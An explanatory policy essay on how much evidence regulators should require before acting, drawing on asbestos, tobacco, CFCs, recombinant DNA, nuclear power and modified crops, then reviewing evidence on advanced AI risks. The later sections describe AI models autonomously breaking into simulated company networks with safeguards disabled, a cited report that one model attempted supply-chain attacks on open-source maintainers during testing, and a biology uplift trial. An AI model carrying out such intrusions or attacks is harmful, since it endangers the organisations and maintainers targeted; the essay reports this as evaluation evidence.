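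Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. The EPA now decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, and considers them only when it chooses how to regulate the risk. In March 2024, it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported, and gave some chlorine factories up to 12 years to replace it. Industry groups challenged the rule in the same appeals court that had struck down the first ban. The EPA told the court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, but dropped that plan in July.

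The number of people who died because the first ban failed is hard to estimate. Americans used about 800,000 tonnes of asbestos in 1973 but only a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, mostly because lawsuits and other rules had driven manufacturers away from it. Mesothelioma killed 2,479 Americans in 1999 and 2,597 in 2015, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The disease usually takes decades to develop, so most of these people must have breathed the fibres well before 1989. They died because companies and governments at that time did little about asbestos despite knowing it was dangerous.

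### What European law requires

The European Union lets regulators act on incomplete evidence. In February 2000, the European Commission said they may use the precautionary principle only when scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect and evaluated it, but still cannot determine the size of the risk with enough certainty. Any measure should be proportionate and consistent with similar ones, take account of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and be open to revision as the science improves. Regulators may also require the producer to supply the missing evidence.

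A court applied these ideas in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers had been adding small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make livestock grow faster. Denmark banned the practice in January 1998 because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee concluded that the feed posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The EU's member governments withdrew their approval of the drug anyway, and Pfizer, which made it, sued.

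The court upheld the ban. It ruled that a government may act without conclusive proof if the data available at the time adequately support the existence of the risk, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on conjecture. A government may also reject its scientists' advice if it explains why and offers scientific reasons of similar quality.

Aarestrup and colleagues (2001) found that resistance to virginiamycin in one kind of gut bacteria from Danish chickens fell from 66% of samples in 1997 to 34% in 2000. The ban seems to have reduced the resistance that regulators feared. We can't tell from this how many human infections the ban prevented, if any.

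The Pfizer standard is very close to the one in the leaded petrol case, although people often describe Europe as cautious and America as demanding proof. Both courts allowed regulators to act on suggestive evidence but not on guesses. The benzene test was stricter mainly because Stevens was interpreting a different statute. In both Europe and America, legislatures can pass laws that let regulators act earlier.

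The European standard has its own weakness, which is that "adequately" is vague. Because governments can also overrule their scientific advisers, they have considerable freedom to decide what is adequate. The duty to give scientific reasons limits that freedom somewhat.

### How tobacco companies used calls for research

Governments acted late on leaded petrol and benzene partly because both were hard to study. The US government also acted late on cigarettes, which were not hard to study. By 1954, several large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer or early death, including one that found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The US Surgeon General did not formally accept that smoking causes lung cancer until 1964, and cigarette packets carried no federal warning until 1966.

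Tobacco companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). But from 1954, they publicly emphasised uncertainty about the harm and supported research organisations that called for more studies. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. When lawmakers insisted on a warning, the companies lobbied to keep it to a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

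The tobacco companies' method worked because no study of smokers can rule out every other cause of their illnesses. An honest scientist will therefore always agree that more research would be useful. The companies paid for some of that research, and journalists reported a debate, which gave legislators who wanted scientists to agree first a reason to wait. Each new study cost very little compared with what the companies earned from another year of cigarette sales, so they could keep asking for more.

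In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe similar campaigns over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Casper and colleagues call this strategy the "Deny and Delay Playbook", and oil companies followed much of it. According to Bommasani and colleagues' California report, Exxon's scientists modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

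S. J. Green, who directed research at British American Tobacco, eventually admitted that people who insist on scientific proof before acting will always cause "inaction and delay", and that guilty parties tend to respond this way first.

### Does a bad history discredit the demand?

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations, all claiming that the evidence is too weak to act on. They come from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a paper opposing climate action in 1990, and the letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent about SB 1047 in 2024. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but Casper and colleagues also warn against judging people by quotations out of context. Bommasani and colleagues write in their California report that they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

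Both are right to be careful. Green may have been right about how the guilty usually react, but innocent people usually ask for proof too. Suppose a quarter of the products that critics call dangerous really are. Suppose also that makers of dangerous products demand more evidence 95% of the time, and that makers of safe ones, who have good reason to want evidence, do so 80% of the time. The demand then raises the probability that a product is dangerous from 25% to only about 28%.

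Hiding results is much stronger evidence of danger than calling for more research. If half of the companies with dangerous products conceal bad findings, and only 5% of those with safe products do, then catching a company concealing them raises the probability that its product is dangerous from 25% to about 77%. The strongest evidence against the tobacco companies was what they knew and did not publish. Without that evidence, their calls for more research would have been unremarkable.

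The historical cases are also a biased sample, because historians write about tobacco and leaded petrol, where the harm turned out to be real, and seldom about companies that demanded evidence of a danger that didn't exist. The famous cases therefore prove that a demand for evidence can lead to many deaths, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

A demand can be right even when the people making it are self-interested. The oil industry wanted a looser benzene limit, but it correctly pointed out that OSHA had not estimated the risk at 10 ppm. The judges who blocked the benzene rule had no profits to protect, but if Nicholson and Landrigan are right, dozens or hundreds of workers died because of the delay.

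A demand for proof of harm is better judged by whether anyone could meet it and who controls the evidence. OSHA was able to produce the risk estimate that Stevens wanted, and had done so by 1987. Nobody could have given the Ethyl Corporation what it asked for, because there was no population without lead to study. Kehoe promised to stop if someone showed harm, but this meant little while his own laboratory did much of the research. The same test applies to demanding proof before requiring tests and monitoring, which can supply missing evidence. When OSHA considered dust in cottonseed mills in 1985, the medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to find out how large the risk was, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower exposure limits, but a regulator that also refused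 the health checks for that reason might never have learned whether it was wrong.

The seventeen academics who asked for a high evidentiary standard for AI in 2024 compare fairly well with the tobacco companies, which tried to control the research and kept their own findings secret. The academics wanted more public research and disclosure, but they didn't define their standard, so nobody can tell whether governments could meet it.

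## What happened when governments acted before proof?

Governments have also restricted technologies because of a theory or a fear, before anyone had demonstrated harm. The restrictions on spray cans, gene splicing, nuclear power and modified crops had very different results. One had among the highest benefits relative to its cost of any regulation in history, and others probably caused deaths.

### The ozone layer

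In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift upwards for years until sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer. But nobody had measured any loss of ozone, and the companies that made CFCs called the theory unproven.

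A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, with a range of 2% to 20%. It advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements. In 1978, the government banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, which accounted for roughly half of American use. Manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon gases, which were flammable but cheaper than CFCs, or to pumps and roll-ons. The government did not ban CFCs in refrigerators, where they were harder to replace.

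The evidence later got weaker. The academy's estimate of the eventual loss, which had risen to 16.5% in 1979, fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984. A government that revised its rules with every new estimate might have repealed the ban. In May 1985, British scientists reported that October ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s, a loss that no model had predicted.

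In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists were still flying through the Antarctic ozone hole to find out whether chlorine had caused it, and they did not announce that it had until after the signing. According to Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, the negotiators acted on the 1974 theory that CFCs could destroy ozone, and did not rely on the hole because nobody had explained it yet.

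The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075 and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the treaty was worth signing if the theory had more than a 0.6% chance of being right. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion and the threshold would have been about 1.5%.

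Later evidence supported the theory. In 2009, a team led by Paul Newman of NASA modelled a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. Another group estimated in 2013 that the treaty would prevent two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. These figures probably overstate what early action achieved, because governments would surely have acted once people noticed the damage. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a late ban would have left the ozone layer thin for most of a century.

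Much of this success was due to cheap substitutes. But many of the gases that replaced CFCs in refrigerators warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put off the experiment.

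In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

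About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA experiments with safeguards that matched the suspected danger, and to keep postponing the most worrying ones. The safeguards included sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

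Experiments soon made the danger look much smaller. Researchers found that the weakened laboratory strain did not settle in the human gut. NIH scientists then ran an experiment close to the one Berg had postponed, giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. These mice were far less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most such research needed no special precautions.

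The rules did hinder some research. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory, because work with human DNA required the strictest containment. The team came home with a rat gene that had contaminated its samples. The company Genentech avoided the rule by building the insulin gene from chemicals, and produced human insulin first. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole affair as a mistake.

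The alarm seems to have been false for most of these experiments, but it delayed one line of research by only months or a few years, and drug companies were selling human insulin by 1982. The rules were easy to relax because they came from an agency that could rewrite them, not from a statute. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. Asilomar also succeeded partly because only a few hundred laboratories did the research, most of them depended on public money, and the scientists who wrote the rules were themselves at risk from an accident.

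### Nuclear power

Scientists knew that radiation causes cancer long before the first nuclear power station was built, but they did not know how often a reactor would fail. A 1975 US government study estimated that the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 was between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. Meanwhile, regulators wrote many new rules. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, by the policy scholar Roger Pielke, cites a count of official guides on acceptable design and construction, which grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply.

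In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that building costs more than doubled every time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Even among plants with the same standard reactor, the first was the cheapest for three of the four designs. Engineers had expected costs to fall, since builders usually get better with practice.

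It is hard to tell how much of this was due to regulation. Pielke, citing Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, reports that reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier, but that difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two groups. Eash-Gates and colleagues traced 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. People who blame regulation often cite this figure, but it shows what the money was spent on, not why it had to be spent. A 1988 government database lists new safety rules, constant redesign, managers preoccupied with inspections and low morale together as causes of the growth in indirect costs.

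Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes of rising costs for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in. Its cost per unit of power more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with the work, another 30% to changes in design and procedure, and the remaining 40% to falling productivity that no rule directly required. In an earlier survey, workers at six plants were idle or unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials or tools.

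The 30% figure is therefore closer to a minimum than a best estimate. Some of the new designs and procedures were also responses to safety rules, and the rules may have indirectly damaged morale. The figure is also a weak basis for judging the cost of a whole plant, because the shell's materials and labour made up only 3% to 4% of the total in 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress, which promotes faster innovation, points out that labour costs rose 18.7% a year between 1976 and 1988, while materials rose 7.7%, and that more than half of the labour bill went to engineers, inspectors and other professionals. Either regulation or bad management could explain this pattern.

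*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, from the Breakthrough Institute, which advocates nuclear power, blames regulation for the high cost of American reactors and rejects the view that companies simply failed to standardise them. Other countries' experience suggests that both explanations are partly right. Pielke notes that South Korea chose one design, built it repeatedly and cut its costs by about 40%. South Korea regulates its reactors too, so safety rules alone cannot explain high American costs. Changing the rules during construction seems to do much more damage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of management and design, and that nobody knows whether the extra rules were worth their cost.

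This uncertainty affects the estimates of deaths. Coal power stations kill people through air pollution, and Winter and Bullock write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early because regulation kept nuclear power from being cheap. If regulation caused only a third of the extra cost, the number could be far smaller. Utilities were also delaying and cancelling reactors for reasons other than regulation. By late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, they had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished units and cancelled nine, partly because borrowing was expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

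### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany is a cleaner test because it closed reactors that were already running. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 and scheduled the rest to close by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly power station records to estimate which stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* put the cost of these deaths at $8.7 billion, or about $7.9 million each. Jarvis, Deschenes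 and Jha (2022) gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year in the journal version of their paper.

They concluded that the phase-out was worth its cost only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger of an accident. A rough calculation supports this. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have such an accident about once in 750 years. If an accident cost €500 billion, closing the ten reactors would be worth about €0.7 billion a year, well below even the low estimate of the phase-out's cost.

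Like the estimate for benzene, the estimate of deaths depends on how much harm researchers assume a small extra exposure does. It also depends on what Germany would have done otherwise. A 2002 law had already committed the country to closing its reactors, and the government had postponed the closures only in 2010, so the 2011 decision changed much less when compared with the original timetable. Supporters of the phase-out add that it strengthened Germany's commitment to wind and solar power. It may have, but Germany could have built the wind farms and closed the coal stations before closing its reactors.

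### Modified crops and Golden Rice

Farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Critics feared that the new genes would cause allergies, spread to wild plants or harm insects, and few long-term studies had examined these risks. The European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the halt had caused undue delay. European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, although they import millions of tonnes of modified soya every year for animal feed.

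The evidence since then has been mostly reassuring about health. The European Commission reviewed 130 research projects in 2010 and concluded that genetic modification is not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. In 2016, the US National Academies found no good evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than other food. The environmental record is more mixed, because weeds that resist the herbicide used on many modified crops have spread widely. However, a 2014 meta-analysis of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that modified crops had raised yields by 22% and reduced pesticide use by 37% on average.

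The most serious charge against the restrictions is that they delayed a crop meant for poor countries. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced that they had modified rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children every year, and that half of them die within a year of going blind. Potrykus blamed regulation for delaying this "Golden Rice" by more than ten years. In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve it for planting, but a court there revoked the approval in April 2024 because scientists disagreed about the risks.

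The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India alone had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002 because of the delay, equivalent to about 24,000 children each dying 60 years early. If the estimate is even roughly right, this false alarm did more harm than many dangers that governments regulate.

Critics doubt that Golden Rice was ready. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that its breeders had still not produced a variety that yielded as much as the rice farmers already grew, and that activists were not to blame. The 2002 rice contained very little beta-carotene. A version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005, so regulation can't explain the first three years of delay. Vitamin capsules also helped reduce vitamin A deficiency among small children in the Philippines, from about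 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008.

These are good reasons to think the 1.4 million figure is too high, but not that the true figure is zero. Rules that make every field trial slow and expensive also slow the breeding that would have fixed the yields. Unlike the rules on recombinant DNA, these restrictions stayed in place after the evidence stopped supporting them. Most of the people who wanted to keep them did not have children who lacked vitamin A.

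### Which mistake is more common?

In 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count false alarms for the European Environment Agency. The agency had already published a volume of case studies about missed harms. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of the opposite mistake, but received none they considered suitable. So for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts, including some from industry. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called an unnecessary regulation or scare, and compared each with reviews by scientific bodies such as the World Health Organization.

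They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence", defined as at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
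| The critic looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American law required a warning label. Scientists later found that the way it causes cancer in rats does not seem to apply to people. American regulators were slow to allow companies to sterilise food with radiation, although studies found it safe for consumers. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize to make up for expected losses from a plant disease, but the disease did far less damage than predicted.

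The fourth false alarm began in early 1976, when a new flu virus infected soldiers at an American army base and one of them died. The virus was related to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of about $135 million, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people got the vaccine, which seems to have caused a rare nerve disease in some of them, and the government faced more than 4,000 lawsuits.

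Yet the decision may have been reasonable, even though it proved a false alarm. The flu epidemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of such a loss, the programme was worth its planned cost when the chance of an epidemic was above roughly 4% for one like 1957's, or 7% for one like 1968's. A fairer criticism of Ford's advisers is that the committee never properly discussed one expert's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared.

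Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. Their count doesn't support this, because they examined only alleged false alarms and had no comparable count of missed harms. They also don't count a case as a false alarm if the evidence is disputed, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a rule was unnecessary. If all 32 disputed cases eventually proved harmless, and governments had regulated every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the cases they examined.

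Louis Anthony Cox made a related objection to *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), where the analysis first appeared. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that a risk could count as "real" under the paper's criteria even when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said, for example, that the criteria treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true and statistical associations as known causes.

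The definition also leaves out the mistake that critics of regulation care about most, which is making a rule far too strict for a real risk. The EPA's ban on asbestos pipe could never count as a false alarm, however much it cost per life saved, because asbestos does kill people. The 88 cases also omit the rules on recombinant DNA, which could reasonably be counted as a fifth false alarm.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that anyone could try. The list does show that critics often call risks false alarms too soon. It includes books from the 1990s that dismissed acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming.

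### Why a better count would not settle it

The harms that a successful rule prevents are hard to count. If governments had banned every use of CFCs in 1975, the Antarctic hole might never have grown large enough for anyone to notice, and people might now consider the ban a false alarm. Similarly, the absence of a laboratory epidemic in the 1970s didn't prove that recombinant DNA was safe, because NIH's rules might have prevented one. People learned that it was safe through experiments and through experience after NIH relaxed those rules. Lost benefits are just as hard to count, since nobody can list the crops that breeders never tried to develop because approval would have cost too much.

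The number of false alarms and missed harms also depends on how readily a government acts. Suppose there are 1,000 suspected dangers and 100 of them are real. A government that requires strong evidence regulates 30, of which 28 are real, so it makes 2 false alarms and misses 72 harms. A government that acts on weaker evidence regulates 200, of which 80 are real, so it makes 120 false alarms and misses 20 harms. A historian in the first country would find hardly any false alarms, but that wouldn't show that its government should regulate more.

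What a government should do depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the strict government's mistakes are as bad as 722 false alarms, and the cautious government's are as bad as 320. If a missed harm is only twice as bad, the totals are 146 and 160, and the strict government does better. The National Academies cite the economist Talbot Page, who argued in 1978 that a reasonable suspicion of danger may be enough to justify a rule when the possible harm is many times larger than the benefits.

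### How to choose a good comparison

Anyone can find a past case that supports either side, so the useful cases are those that resemble the decision at hand. Four features matter most in judging the resemblance. The first is whether the harm and the rule can be undone, because waiting is more dangerous when the harm is permanent and acting is more dangerous when the rule is. The second is how fast the harm spreads, which determines whether a government would have time to respond after the first signs. The third is whether good substitutes exist, because people then lose less from a restriction. The fourth is whether the people who hold the evidence gain by hiding it, in which case a government may learn little by waiting.

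| Case | Can people undo the harm? | How fast could it spread? | Were there good substitutes? | Who held the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Only over many decades | Slowly | Yes for spray cans, later for the rest | Mostly independent scientists |
| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps not, if a dangerous organism escaped | Possibly very fast | Yes, weakened bacteria | The researchers, who published it |
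| Nuclear power | Not for decades near a major accident | Within days, around one site | Mainly coal, which was deadlier | Companies and regulators |
| Modified crops | Usually, though genes may spread to wild plants | Over several growing seasons | Yes in Europe, fewer for Golden Rice | Mostly the seed companies |

On this test, the ozone treaty is a poor argument for closing nuclear reactors. Both restrictions were meant to prevent lasting damage, but a family that gave up spray deodorant could buy a roll-on, while a German town that lost its reactor got much of its power from coal. Nuclear power also shows that rules can be hard to undo. After building almost no reactors for 30 years, American companies had lost many of the necessary skills, and two new reactors in Georgia cost about $35 billion. The recombinant DNA rules are the best example of rules that people could correct, because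 research continued under them and produced the evidence for relaxing them.

Advanced AI doesn't match any of these cases on all four features. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that other people have downloaded. Either kind can reach millions of users much faster than a new seed or reactor could. Older models are good substitutes for some purposes, but not for what only a more capable model could do. Banning more capable models might therefore sacrifice as much as closing reactors did, while requiring tests before release is closer to the Asilomar safeguards. Developers hold much of the evidence, as tobacco companies did, although Bommasani and colleagues note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks with thresholds that are supposed to trigger action. They say it remains to be seen whether the companies will keep to them. The comparison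 with Asilomar is weakest on the risk that worries people most, which is losing control of AI. Biologists could give altered bacteria to mice and see whether the mice fell ill, but nobody has an equally convincing way to test whether people would keep control of a system more capable than any that exists.

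## How strong is the evidence about advanced AI?

When Lofgren wrote in 2024 that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, few people had tested the question directly. By late 2026 there was much more evidence, of very different kinds. Governments had observed some harms, and researchers had run experiments and simulations, but people still relied on forecasts for the worst outcomes. A demanding standard would require independent measurements of the effect itself, under conditions close to real ones.

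### Cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In "The Last Ones", one of its early networks, which were easy targets, a full attack took 32 steps. AISI estimated that these would take a person 20 hours. In results published in May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both models then beat the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

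AISI also spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On December 1, AISI announced that two had broken in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

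Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The main doubt is whether the simulation resembles a working company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching for intruders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today.

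Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). His judgment is informed by the weak security the NCSC often finds, but nobody has measured the share.

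The test was run without safeguards, but that limit may soon matter less. Haigh cited AISI's finding that open models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the leading ones, and he expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. People who run a model on their own computers can often remove its safeguards, so a test without safeguards would then be a better guide to what attackers can do. Earlier in the year, AISI had cautioned that its measurements of the gap could not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps.

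Other tests show that the abilities have limits. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

Developers also classify their own models. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. Such a label is hard to weigh, because a company that restricts its own product has a reason not to exaggerate the danger, but calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of such advertising, some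 of whom pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results are more persuasive than either company's, because AISI doesn't sell models.

There is also observed harm. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Casado's narrow definition of marginal risk would exclude this harm, but a larger number of successful attacks adds risk even if each one resembles attacks from ten years ago.

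The size of the increase is harder to establish. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Those totals cover attacks of every kind, so readers can't tell from them how many would have happened without AI.

The most prominent case is also uncertain. On November 26, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution. The site for universal credit, a benefit that millions of people receive, came back after six days, while the pension services were still offline. Payments continued, and the department found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary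 committee that the attack was "AI-enabled". However, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not explain what the AI had done, and that Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI. The government has not said which agency made the assessment. The attack clearly disrupted services, but the evidence that AI was involved would not meet a demanding standard unless the investigation produces better evidence.

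A regulator could therefore say with some confidence that AI helps ordinary attackers, and that the best models can break into a fairly well-secured simulated network on their own. None of these attacks is known to have come near the mass casualties or $500 million of damage that SB 1047 was written to prevent. The evidence for harm on that scale is still a forecast, though a forecast based on measured abilities is better than one based on speculation about future models.

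### Biological weapons

Models have done well on written biology tests for some time, but that doesn't show that they can help an amateur in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on that question so far.

Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Everyone worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet. The people judging the results did not know who was in which group.

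Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Only nine people succeeded, so the result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI users being about a quarter as likely to succeed as non-users to 2.6 times as likely.

The trial is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. With a 5% false positive rate, a result that isn't statistically significant should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The AI group scored slightly worse, which should lower it somewhat further.

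Other results from the trial, however, suggest that AI helps. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, although this could still be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

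Suppose that amateurs have a 0.1% chance each year of causing an epidemic that would cost $1 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If AI made them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which is the central estimate, the expected loss would rise by $400 million a year. At the top of the range it would rise by $1.6 billion, and at the bottom it would fall by $260 million. At the central estimate, a safeguard that cost $100 million a year would be worth having if it removed more than a quarter of the added risk. The 0.1% is invented, and succeeding at a laboratory task is very different from causing an epidemic, but the example shows that an effect too small for this trial to detect could still justify a rule.

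The trial could understate or overstate how much AI would help beginners in practice. Its models date from mid-2025, and later ones may be more useful. The participants were inexperienced at using AI and had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, removed the models' usual safety filters, and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. Because the trial tested only beginners, it is weak evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist, who is better able to notice when a model is wrong.

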